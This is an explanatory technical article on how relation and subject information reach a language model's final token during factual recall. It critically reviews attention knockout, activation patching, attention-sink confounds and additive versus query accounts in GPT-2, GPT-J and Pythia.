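# When relation and subject information reach the final token during factual recall in language models

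## How the final token gathers the parts of a fact

Factual recall is when a language model completes a sentence with a fact that it learned in training and that the sentence does not contain. Given the text "Beats Music is owned by", a model that has learned the fact continues with "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and proposed the account of recall that later experiments have tested. Such a fact has three parts: the subject is the thing asked about (Beats Music), the relation is what is asked about it (owned by), and the attribute is the answer (Apple). Some papers use "entity" for the subject and "object" for the attribute.

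Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the definitions are a little rougher in practice. Geva and colleagues count every token outside the subject as part of the relation, including "is", "owned" and "by". They treat the single token the model predicts next as the attribute, even if it is only the start of a name ("Wash" for "Washington").

The last token of the prompt, here "by", is part of the relation and also the position from which the model computes its prediction. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) separates these two roles. In the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", it treats "played" as the relation and puts "for" in a category of its own. Because the final token already carries a small part of the relation, researchers who write that the relation "reaches" this token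 mean information from the other relation words.

### From the prompt to the prediction

Most of the models in this line of work are decoder-only transformers, the design behind the GPT series. Such a model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is its hidden state, $x_i^{\ell}$. Each layer adds two updates to it:

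$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention sublayer and $m_i^{\ell}$ from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. The hidden state is therefore a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. They note that what one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. After the top layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

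The MLP processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For a given position, a head assigns a weight to every position it can attend to, with the weights adding up to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of those positions' value vectors, which are computed from their states, and the result goes into the update. In a decoder-only model, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the final token can attend to the whole prompt.

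*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention is the only mechanism a transformer has for mixing information between tokens. Whatever the final token's state contains about Beats Music must therefore have entered through attention, which makes attention a natural place to intervene.

The information does not have to travel directly, though. The word "owned" comes after "Beats Music", so its hidden state can take up subject information, which the final token can then get from "owned". In "The capital of France is", the relation comes first, so the hidden state at "France" can already contain some information about "capital of". Blocking a position is therefore not quite the same as blocking the information its word expresses, and this imprecision affects every experiment that intervenes by position.

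### The three-step account

Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps. First, MLP updates in the early layers enrich the state at the last subject token with a wide range of information associated with the subject. Next, information from the relation words reaches the final token. Finally, in the upper layers, attention heads at the final token extract from the subject's state the attribute that fits the relation.

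In their example of this enrichment, from the 48-layer version of GPT-2, one of the dominant components that the MLP of layer 20 adds to the state of "Beats Music" raises the scores of "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod", "cloud" and "software", among others, but nothing yet marks "Apple" as the owner.

They also ran a gradient analysis on the same prompt to estimate how much the state at each position and layer contributes to the score of "Apple". The word "owned" mattered only in the first few layers. The subject tokens stayed relevant until deep in the network, and by the top layer nearly all the relevance was at the final position. Across the whole dataset, the subject tokens stayed relevant for about two thirds of the depth on average. This fits the account, but gradients only estimate the effect of small changes, without altering the computation. The attention-blocking experiments gave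 stronger evidence, because blocking attention to the relation words harmed predictions in earlier layers than blocking attention to the subject did.

The account has become standard. Niwa and colleagues call it influential, and Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, treat its main elements as part of a "canonical picture", though they note that later work found several mechanisms whose contributions add up. Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the model answered correctly, and they observed the extraction step in about 70% of those. They therefore describe a common route of successful recall, and there may well be others.

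### Three meanings of "first"

"The relation arrives first" means that relation information reaches the final token at an earlier layer than subject information does. The model computes layer 1 for all positions of the prompt, then layer 2, and so on. Layer 20 can use only what layers 1 to 19 have produced, so layer numbers give the order of the steps but not how long they take. The same layer number can also correspond to different relative depths in different models. Layer 20 is 42% of the way up the 48-layer GPT-2 and 71% of the way up the 28-layer GPT-J, which is why comparisons between models usually divide the layer number by the total.

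Even with depth as the agreed scale, researchers attach at least three different claims to the same sentence.

An attention edge links a position to one it attends to. Geva and colleagues claim that cutting the final token's edges to the relation words disrupts factual recall in earlier layers than cutting its edges to the subject. The layers where each cut disrupts recall are those where information needed for the answer reaches the final token.

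*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) makes a claim about how the final token's state controls the model's output. Suppose an experimenter inserts the final token's state from one prompt into another. From some layer on, the inserted state makes the model answer a different question about the same country. From some layer on, possibly a different one, it also makes the model give a different country's answer. The relation comes first, in this sense, if the question starts to change at a lower layer than the country does.

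The order can also be defined by decoding, in which case the relation comes first if a word for it becomes readable at an earlier layer than the answer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, use the logit lens, which applies the model's output projection to an intermediate hidden state as though it came from the last layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For "The official religion in Thailand is", they expect "religion" to rank first at the final token in the middle layers and "Buddhism" to replace it in later layers.

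One of these claims can be true when another is false. A state may contain a readable trace of the relation that has no effect on the next token, as Agarwal stresses. A state may also affect the next token without the relation being readable in it, since the output projection belongs to the top layer and, as Geva and colleagues concede, only approximates what a lower state encodes, especially in early layers. Some relations are also hard to decode because they have no obvious label. "Religion" fits the Thailand prompt, but for "is owned by" somebody has to decide whether "owner", "company" or "property" would count. And an attention edge may matter in layer 10 even though the state it feeds cannot redirect the output until several layers later.

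### Attention knockout

Attention knockout, the method of Geva and colleagues, removes chosen edges and leaves everything else in place. A head $j$ in layer $\ell$ computes its weights as

$$A^{\ell,j} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^{\ell,j}(K^{\ell,j})^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M^{\ell,j}\right)$$

The matrices $Q$ and $K$ (queries and keys) are projections of the hidden states from the layer below, and their product gives each pair of positions a raw score. The number $d_h$ is the size of the head's vectors. The mask $M$ is zero for every permitted pair and minus infinity where the second position comes later in the text, which is how the model keeps positions from attending to what follows them. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$, the experimenter sets one more entry to minus infinity, in every head of the layer:

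$$M_{rc}^{\ell,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for all heads } j$$

Softmax exponentiates the scores, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the weight from $r$ to $c$ becomes zero. The experimenter then compares the probability of the original answer before and after this change. If it falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the relative change is −60%.

Blocking the flow of information to the final token in a single layer may have little effect, because the same information can reach it in a neighbouring layer. Experimenters therefore block several consecutive layers at once, called the knockout window, and slide the window up the network. This makes the results less precise. If recall suffers when the window is centred on layer 15, something in that window mattered, but not necessarily layer 15. The method also misses information that reached the final token in layers below the window.

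A knockout also changes the weights that it does not target. They must still add up to 1, so softmax spreads the removed weight over the remaining positions in proportion to what they already had. *WISH* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of vision-language models, derives this from the softmax formula. If the blocked positions held a total weight of $\beta$, every surviving weight $\alpha$ becomes

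$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

In an example with one attention head and a prompt reduced to four positions, the final token puts 0.60 of its attention weight on the first token, 0.25 on the subject, 0.10 on the relation and 0.05 on itself.

| Blocked position | First token | Subject | Relation | Final token itself | Survivors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
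| Relation | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.11 |
| Subject | 0.80 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| First token | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.5 |

Blocking the relation here removes its weight of 0.10 and increases the other weights by only a ninth. Blocking the first token has a much larger effect, multiplying every other weight by 2.5.

The 0.60 is realistic. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, puts almost 80% of its attention on the marker that opens the text. They argue that this concentration is useful because it limits how much the layers mix the tokens together. In one head of Gemma 7B, they found that the opening marker had the smallest value vector, so attending to it added almost nothing. The first token therefore receives attention from heads that have no update to make.

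If the first token's value vector in the toy head were exactly zero, the head's update before the knockout would be the sum of the other three value vectors, weighted by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The knockout would keep those proportions but make the update 2.5 times as long. The layers above might then receive a state well outside their normal range, even though the knockout removed nothing from the update. A collapse in the answer's probability would therefore be poor evidence that the first token carried part of the fact.

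This complicates the comparison between subject and relation, because the first token often belongs to one of them. In "Beats Music is owned by" it is part of the subject, and in "The capital of France is" the word "The" counts as part of the relation. Some models put a special marker before the text, and the marker is then the first token. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy and colleagues (2025) block the first token as a separate source, alongside the subject, the relation and the final token.

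### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of the model's computation instead of cutting it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic recipe: run the model on one prompt and save its internal activations, then run it on a second prompt, overwrite chosen activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes. The prompt that supplies the activations is the donor and the other is the receiver. For the final token, at position $N$, the replacement rule is

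$$x_N^{\ell}(\text{receiver}) \leftarrow x_N^{\ell}(\text{donor})$$

The layers above $\ell$ then run as usual and still attend to the receiver's own subject and relation positions, which the patch does not change.

The choice of prompts determines what the patch can show. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". The landmark stays the same, so any effect of the patch relates to the requested attribute. Agarwal's pairs also change one part of the prompt at a time. When the receiver is about the capital of France and the donor is about the language of France, the answer "French" shows that the patch changed the requested attribute. If the donor is instead about the capital of Japan, the answer "Tokyo" shows that the patch changed the country.

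The France–France pair is ambiguous because "French" is also the donor's own answer, so the patch may have copied it. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, avoid this by transplanting hidden states between prompts that differ in both subject and relation. They look for the answer that combines the donor's relation with the receiver's subject. If the donor prompt is about the language of Japan and the receiver prompt is about the capital of France, that answer is "French", which neither prompt would have produced alone.

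Patching copies the final token's state at a given layer from one prompt, the donor, into another. If both prompts end in the same word at the same position, their final tokens have identical embeddings, so patching at the embedding changes nothing. At the top layer, the final token's state alone determines the prediction, so patching there always transfers the donor's answer. Experiments are needed to find the layers in between at which the relation and the answer begin to transfer.

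A successful patch shows that the inserted state is sufficient to redirect the output, while a knockout that impairs recall shows that the blocked edges were necessary. A knockout with little effect does not show that the edges were unused, because other components can compensate for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components restored about 70% of the missing effect.

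Layer numbers also mean different things in the two methods. A knockout around layer 10 blocks information that moves to the final token near that layer, whereas a patch at layer 10 carries over everything the final token has accumulated by then. Once the relation has arrived, blocking its edges to the final token may do no further harm, but a patch at a higher layer can still transfer it. The effect of knocking out the relation can therefore peak at layer 10 even if patches first succeed at layer 14.

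## The original attention-blocking experiment in GPT-2 and GPT-J

The claim that relation information reaches the final token before subject information comes from attention knockout experiments by Geva and colleagues. They found this order in both models they tested, the 48-layer GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and the 28-layer GPT-J with 6 billion. Most of the checks in their appendix support this result, but a check on the first token of the prompt shows that a good part of the relation's apparent effect does not come from the relation.

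### The prompts

The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records covering about 34 relations. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to test ways of rewriting single facts inside a model.

Geva and colleagues sampled prompts with the same procedure as Meng and colleagues. The model receives the opening of a factual sentence and continues it, always taking the most probable next token. If the continuation contains the correct attribute before any other capitalised word, all the text before the attribute becomes a prompt. The model may therefore have generated part of a prompt, which would explain wordings such as "Edvard Grieg, playing the" and "Cabernet Franc, which is named for the region of". The procedure gave 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. Since each model has its own sample, small differences between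 their results could come from the prompts.

The models often give these answers fairly low probabilities. In a sample of 1,000 such prompts, Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the correct token an average probability of 27%. The knockout results are relative changes, so a 60% fall would lower a probability of 27% to about 11%. The correct token could still be the most likely one at 11%, in which case the model's answer would not change.

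### The two peaks

Geva and colleagues stopped the final token from attending to one of three groups: the subject tokens, the other tokens before the final one, or itself. They did this for each layer in turn, blocking attention in a window of layers around it, nine in GPT-2 (19% of the network) and five in GPT-J (18%). The second group represents the relation. In "Siemiatycze is located in the country of", it consists of "is", "located", "in", "the" and "country". In "Edvard Grieg, playing the", it consists of the comma and "playing".

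Blocking the final token's attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest falls in the middle-upper layers. These are also the layers where attention most often extracts the answer. Blocking its attention to the relation lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. The paper concludes that the two kinds of information reach the final token in separate stages.

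The experiment locates the stages only roughly, because two nine-layer windows overlap unless their centres are at least nine layers apart. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP receives the output of that layer's attention. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its MLPs can first use new information from attention one layer later, but this delay hardly matters with a five-layer window.

Independent evidence supports the late subject stage in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise to some input tokens and then restores clean activations to see which ones recover the answer. Adding noise to the subject cut the answer's average probability from 27% to 8.5%. They then restored the clean attention updates at one position across ten neighbouring layers. This had the largest effect at the final token around layer 32, two thirds of the way up, where the average probability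 recovered to 16.5%. Attention therefore seems to bring subject information to the final token at roughly the depth where the knockouts had the largest effect. The experiment does not show when relation information arrives, because the noise was added only to the subject and, in one variant, the token after it.

### Prompts that begin with the subject or with the relation

Geva and colleagues tested whether the early relation peak depends on word order by repeating the knockouts separately on prompts that open with the subject and prompts where the subject comes later. In both sets, blocking the subject hurt predictions in the same range of layers, and the relation peak preceded the subject peak. But in prompts where the relation comes first, blocking the relation hurt predictions more, and did so across all the layers.

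Word order changes several things at once, which two of the example prompts illustrate:

| | "Siemiatycze is located in the country of" | "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is" |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the relation also hides the first token | No | Yes |
| Blocking the subject also hides the first token | Yes | No |
| The relation words can contain subject information | Yes | No |
| The subject's state can contain relation information | No | Yes |
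| Words nearest the final token | Relation | Subject |

The last row matters because the final token might attend to nearby words in low layers and distant words in higher ones, which would make the relation arrive first in subject-first prompts. In prompts like the one about Pietro Mennea, the relation is farther from the final token than the subject is, yet the relation peak still came first. This is evidence against distance as the whole explanation. However, blocking attention to the relation in these prompts also blocks attention to the first token, which turned out to matter a great deal.

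### The first-position effect

Geva and colleagues blocked one token at a time in individual prompts. Hiding the first token from the final token typically caused a substantial drop in the probability of the model's prediction, whatever the first word was. To see how much this had affected the main result, they repeated the experiment on all the prompts with the first token left visible.

Both peaks were lower but still occurred at different depths. The largest drop in the answer's probability from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. The effect of blocking the relation shrank more. In GPT-J, blocking the relation anywhere in layers 5 to 20 had consistently reduced the answer's probability by about 20%, but with the first token visible, the reduction was less than 5%. At least three quarters of the relation effect in the middle of GPT-J therefore depended on hiding the first token.

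All of this difference must come from prompts that open with the relation. In subject-first prompts, the relation group never includes the first token, so sparing that token changes nothing. If half the prompts opened with the relation, an average difference of 15 percentage points would mean a difference of 30 points in those prompts. This fits the first check, in which the relation effect was larger and more spread out in relation-first prompts. The authors attribute that pattern to a bias toward the first position.

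The first token can hardly have carried the relation. In a decoder-only model it attends only to itself, so its state is the same in every prompt that opens with the same token, and the state at "The" contains no information about a later phrase such as "mother tongue".

Research on attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their meaning, helps explain why the position matters more than the word. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on 300 texts of 40 tokens each. Tokens in the second half of a text gave 56% of their attention to the first position, averaged over the heads of layers 4 to 11. This share stayed at 56% when the researchers erased the first token's own embedding, but fell below 2% when they gave that token the second token's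 position vector.

GPT-2's attention to the first position comes partly from a fixed bias that every attention head adds to its queries. This bias matches the key that the first position produces, so later tokens give that position a high score regardless of what either token is. When Ran-Milo and colleagues set the bias to zero, the first position's share of attention fell to 25%. They stress that other architectures must produce attention sinks in other ways. GPT-J is presumably one of these, since it encodes positions by rotating queries and keys and has no learned position vectors.

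In the example head described earlier, blocking the relation alone multiplied the surviving weights by 1.11. Blocking the relation and the first token together raises the multiplier to 3.33, and blocking the subject and the first token together raises it to 6.67. Most of the weight removed in these last two cases had contributed little to the head's output, because first tokens have unusually small value vectors, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports.

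The Gemma 7B head that Barbero and colleagues examined becomes active only when the previous token is an apostrophe. If an experimenter hides the opening marker at any other time, the head's attention must shift to other tokens, and the head may write a full-sized update when it should have written almost nothing. In a related test on the same model, Barbero and colleagues removed the marker altogether. Attention then spread more evenly over the text, and changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the other tokens' states much more than it did with the marker present.

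*Lost in the Middle* (2025) found a similar pattern in free recall, where a model must reproduce the items of a list in any order. Disrupting attention to the first token harmed recall across the entire sequence, while disrupting attention to other positions harmed it only locally. Such general damage could lower an answer's probability without removing any part of the fact.

The corrected figures may slightly understate the effect of blocking the subject. If a prompt opens with a one-token subject, sparing the first token means the subject knockout blocks nothing. Some of the drop from 60% to 40% could come from such prompts. The same correction reduces the effect of blocking the relation less, because the relation token it spares is often just "The".

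### The last token of the subject

Many subjects consist of several tokens, and Geva and colleagues tested which of them supplies the information. In GPT-2, they blocked the final token's attention to all but one of the subject tokens. The answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when they left an earlier subject token unblocked, but the prediction was usually unaffected when they left the last one unblocked.

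This may explain why subject information reaches the final token late. The last subject token is the first position that can attend to the whole name, and its representation is then enriched over many layers. Before that enrichment, attending to the last subject token would give the final token little useful information. A relation word like "owned" may need much less processing.

The rule about the last subject token has exceptions. In causal traces of single prompts, Meng and colleagues found that the first word of "Windows Media Player" was decisive for recalling the manufacturer. Similarly, GPT-2 did not need the word "Electric" to place Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters in Tokyo.

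The test's result is also hard to reconcile with the first-position effect. When a prompt begins with a subject of several tokens, sparing only the last subject token hides the prompt's first token, which should have caused a substantial loss by itself. Geva and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy. The result may have come mostly from prompts in which the subject appears later, which do not have this problem.

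### Window size

Geva and colleagues repeated the main experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers in both models. Longer windows caused larger losses, as expected when more edges are blocked. An early relation peak and a later subject peak appeared at every size, except in GPT-2 with a one-layer window, where blocking the relation made no significant difference.

The authors suggest that GPT-2 processes the relation over several layers. In GPT-J, the relation peak appeared even with single-layer windows, perhaps because GPT-J has fewer layers to divide the processing among. Meng and colleagues offer the same explanation for why, in their own traces, attention at the last subject token mattered more in the first layers of GPT-J than in those of GPT-2.

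The GPT-2 exception may instead be a side effect of hiding the first token. The window tests used the main experiment's method, so blocking the relation still hid the first token in every relation-first prompt. Hiding it in one of 48 layers may do little harm, but the disturbance could accumulate over nine consecutive layers. The tests cannot distinguish this effect from relation information arriving gradually, so the stability of the early peak across window sizes is weaker evidence than it looks.

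The largest windows add little because they overlap so much. In GPT-J, a 21-layer window covers three quarters of the network, and any two complete windows of that length share at least 14 layers, so the position of a peak depends on the few layers they do not share.

### What is left of the early relation stage

With the first token visible, both models still show an early relation peak, but in GPT-J it must lie in the very early layers. Blocking attention in windows around layers 5 to 20 causes a drop of less than 5%. Since the five-layer window around layer 5 starts at layer 3, an earlier peak must depend mainly on the first two layers or so. The two stages keep their order and are further apart, but GPT-J no longer has a long relation stage that extends into the middle of the network.

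The gradient analysis points the same way without blocking anything. For each position $i$ and layer $\ell$, Geva and colleagues took the gradient of the predicted token's score $f_c$ with respect to the hidden state and multiplied it entry by entry with that state. The length of the resulting vector, as a share of the total over all positions, measures the position's relevance:

$$s_i^{\ell} = \frac{\left\lVert \nabla_{x_i^{\ell}} f_c \odot x_i^{\ell} \right\rVert_2}{\sum_k \left\lVert \nabla_{x_k^{\ell}} f_c \odot x_k^{\ell} \right\rVert_2}$$

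On average across the prompts, the relation words were relevant in the first few layers of both models and less relevant after that. The analysis does not change the attention weights, so the rescaling that follows a knockout cannot distort it. It also counts every route from a state to the output, including routes through other positions. A low score for "owned" at layer 10 therefore suggests that the model has already copied the useful information from that word to other positions.

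The scores also have weaknesses. Because they are shares, a relation word's score falls when the final token's score rises, even if nothing else has changed. Meng and colleagues also found that integrated gradients, a related gradient method, was very sensitive to local features and less informative than causal tracing about the overall course of recall. Still, the scores agree with the knockouts, which gives them some support. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, which plots the first token as a separate source, also found that GPT-2 depends on the relation most in the very early layers.

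The subject-first prompts probably provide the best evidence for an early relation stage. Blocking the relation in these prompts leaves the first token visible, and the subject's state cannot contain the relation because the subject comes before it. The relation words may contain some information about the subject, but not much in the first few layers, when the model has barely begun to enrich the subject. Distance remains a problem because the relation words come directly before the final token, whose state at this depth may encode little more than the fact that "by" follows "owned".

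Testing relation-first prompts with the first token left visible would remove most of that doubt. Geva and colleagues checked the effect of word order and the effect of leaving the first token visible, but not both together.

The experiment measured only the drop in the original answer's probability, which would occur whether the final token lost only the relation or the model was damaged more generally. The model's new answers would also help distinguish these cases. If only the relation were lost, the model should tend to produce another fact about Beats Music, perhaps a product or a founder, whereas general damage should produce less relevant words.

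### Leakage between positions

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that blocking an edge does not undo what passed between the two positions in earlier layers, a limitation they call information leakage. Blocking the edge across a range of layers reduces the problem but does not remove it. They add that they mainly aimed to find critical edges, and that an edge is critical if blocking it damages the prediction, whether or not information has leaked.

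This defence works for the peaks but not for the layers where blocking had little effect. Suppose that blocking "The mother tongue of" in layers 5 to 20 has almost no effect once the first token is visible. The final token may already have received the relation in the first few layers, as the three-step account implies. But some of the relation information may instead have moved into the state at "Mennea" and reached the final token later, together with the subject information rather than before it.

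In subject-first prompts, relation information cannot reach the final token through the subject tokens. In relation-first prompts it can, but an experimenter could prevent this by also blocking the subject's attention to the relation words. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a knockout study of how a model chooses among named options, uses this type of block. It cuts the edges from an option's name to its description, as well as the edges into the options' marker tokens, again in windows of a few layers. Geva and colleagues cut only edges into the final token, so their results on relation-first prompts do not show how much of the relation information arrives early and how much arrives with the subject information.

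## Whether extracting the answer depends on the relation arriving first

Under the three-step account, the relation has to arrive first. Geva and colleagues describe the final token's state, once it contains the relation, as a query to the subject's state, which attention heads in the upper layers use to pick out the requested attribute. The heads cannot use this query before the model has formed it. In a rival account, the model adds what it reads from the subject to what it reads from the relation. Order does not affect a sum, so the relation could arrive early without recall depending on it.

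### What a relation query can change

Through head $j$ of layer $\ell$, the final token $N$ receives this from the subject's state $x_s$:

$$A_{Ns}^{\ell,j}\; x_s^{\ell-1}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,j}$$

Here $A$ is the attention weight and $W_{VO}$ is a fixed matrix that turns a state into the head's output. In a subject-first prompt, the subject's state contains nothing about the relation, so the relation can affect only the attention weight. The model therefore selects an attribute by increasing the weights of heads that read the right kind of fact and decreasing the weights of the others.

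So if the query account is right, a head that extracts nationalities should attend to "Michael Jordan" when the correct answer is a country and largely ignore the name when it is a sport. On the additive account, the head can attend to the name in both cases.

### Extraction events

To find where the answer enters the final token's state, Geva and colleagues read each attention update as vocabulary and compared its top token with the model's eventual prediction:

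$$t^* = \arg\max(p_N^L), \qquad t' = \arg\max(E\,a_N^{\ell})$$

The vector $p_N^L$ contains the output probabilities, $a_N^{\ell}$ is the attention update to the final token in layer $\ell$, and $E$ is the embedding matrix. A layer where $t' = t^*$ counts as an extraction event.

Attention produced at least one extraction event in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts and 76.7% of the GPT-J prompts, in about two layers per prompt on average. MLP updates did so in 31.3% of the GPT-2 prompts and 41% of the GPT-J prompts. Extraction by MLPs is also relevant to multilingual models.

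The researchers then repeated the count while blocking the final token's attention to various positions.

| Positions blocked | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All non-subject positions | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All non-subject positions except the final token | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Final token only | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| All except the last subject token and the final token | 44.4% | 34.8% |
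| All except the final token | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| All except the first token | 0% | 0% |

In GPT-2, blocking the non-subject positions seems to affect extraction almost as much as blocking the subject, but those positions include the final token, which by the upper layers has collected information from the whole prompt. Blocking only the other non-subject words leaves the rate at 42.1%. In both models, extraction therefore depends more on access to the subject than to the relation words.

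Extraction still occurred in 32.9% of the GPT-2 prompts when the final token could attend only to itself. A final token such as "by" cannot identify the owner of Beats Music, so the necessary information must have arrived in layers where attention was not blocked. Some of these extraction events probably repeat an answer already in the token's state. A rate of about 30% is therefore close to what remains when no new information arrives, and blocking the subject reduces both models to about that rate.

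Both accounts predict these losses. If the relation works as a query, removing it leaves nothing to specify which attribute the heads should extract. If the model adds contributions, removing the relation words also removes whatever other heads in the same layer read from them, and "Paris" may then outrank "France" in the layer's total. The rates show that both sources matter, but not how the model combines them.

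Geva and colleagues also checked whether attention merely copies an answer that already ranks first in the subject's state. At extraction events, the attribute ranked first in the attention update, but its average rank in the subject's state was 999.5, roughly the top 2% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The heads therefore do more than copy the top token, but this does not mean that the relation directs them, because the fixed matrix $W_{VO}$ could raise the attribute from rank 1,000 to rank 1 by itself.

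The same paper gives some reason to think that extraction may not depend on the relation arriving first. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose matrix, read through the token embeddings, links one of the subject's tokens to the attribute, such as "iPod" to "Apple". This link is the same for every prompt, although the relation could still affect how strongly the head attends to the subject.

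Geva and colleagues also tested how much processing each position needs. They took states from the embeddings or from layers 1, 5, 10 or 20 and fed them to the attention sublayers of later layers in place of the current ones. Early subject states reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Early non-subject states did less harm, except for bare embeddings, which lowered the rate from 68% to 5%. With non-subject states from layer 1, the rate was 59%. Geva and colleagues conclude that the non-subject positions are "ready" very early.

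Relation words need about one layer of processing, while the subject needs many. This difference explains how the relation can arrive early, but it also weakens the case that extracting the answer depends on the relation arriving first. A model that moved each kind of information as soon as it was usable would show the same order even if nothing in the upper layers depended on that order.

### The additive account

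Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that models recall facts mainly by adding independent contributions, none of which would reliably give the answer alone. They worked mostly with the open model Pythia-2.8B and 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. They kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens.

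Their main tool is direct logit attribution, which calculates how much one component adds to each token's output score. This works because the final state is a sum of component outputs and the step from state to scores is nearly linear. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over positions, so Chughtai and colleagues could divide it further. Leaving out normalisation, position $k$ contributes this much to the score of token $a$ through one head:

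$$c_{k \to a}^{\ell,j} = A_{Nk}^{\ell,j}\; x_k^{\ell-1}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,j}\, u_a$$

The vector $u_a$ is the part of the output projection that belongs to token $a$. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* also splits head outputs by source token and focuses on the subject's last token.

Adding up a head's contributions to the correct answer from the subject tokens, and separately from the relation tokens, gives two numbers for each head. Chughtai and colleagues average these over all prompts with the same relation and define three types:

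- A subject head contributes more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation.
- A relation head contributes more than ten times as much from the relation as from the subject.
- A mixed head has a ratio between these limits.

The cutoffs separating subject heads from relation heads are admittedly somewhat arbitrary, but the two groups behave differently. Some subject heads extract facts the prompt didn't ask for. One still promoted "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of cities when the prompt asks for a capital, and which country it names makes little difference. The MLPs at the final token also promote many answers of the right type.

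An example with invented scores shows how this can produce the right answer. Suppose the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, and there are only four candidate tokens.

| Token | Score from the subject | Score from the relation | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 | 87% |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4% |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4% |
| Egypt | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4% |

The subject's scores alone would give Italy and Rome 48% each, and the relation's scores alone would give Italy, Spain and Egypt 33% each. Only Italy is in both groups, and softmax turns its lead of three points into a probability of 87%. The result would be the same whether the subject's scores entered in layer 10 and the relation's in layer 30, or the other way round.

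A mixed head in Pythia-2.8B shows the same arithmetic on a smaller scale. When the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's sport, the relation tokens add 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball" through this head. The subject tokens favour "basketball", and the head's total is higher for "basketball" (1.43) than for "games" (1.35).

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, excluding several components that lowered it. Removing any one group's direct contribution increased the model's loss on all eight relations reported, and on six of them, removing the relation heads increased it more than removing the subject heads. The model's lower-ranked answers also look like the result of adding separate contributions. For the Eiffel Tower's country, it ranked France first, followed by Belgium, a wrong country, and Paris,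 a city.

To test whether relation heads depend on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts with the same relation but different subjects. Average performance did not fall for sports, and the correct answer's lead shrank only slightly for countries. The heads' contribution is therefore largely independent of the subject, as the additive account requires.

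A model can, in principle, recall facts without the relation reaching the final token first. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs that recalls facts perfectly in a simplified setting, where a special token marks each relation. One head attends to the relation and another to the subject. Because there is only one layer, the final token cannot take in the relation first and then use it to query the subject. Larger models may work differently.

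The measurements in Pythia are less decisive than they look, because direct logit attribution counts only direct effects on the output. Suppose one head brings the relation to the final token and a later head uses it to decide how strongly to attend to the subject. Direct logit attribution would attribute the resulting score entirely to the subject. Since every transformer's final state is a sum, any mechanism will look additive at that step. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to test whether the relation changes what the heads take from the subject.

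### Whether the relation changes what heads read

Chughtai and colleagues compared the attention of several subject heads across prompts that asked different things about Michael Jordan. One head attended strongly to the name whatever the prompt asked. Another, which extracts facts about countries, attended to the name more when the prompt asked for a country or a city. The query account predicts this behaviour, but the researchers found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries. The comparison suggests that Pythia-2.8B relies mainly on addition, with some querying.

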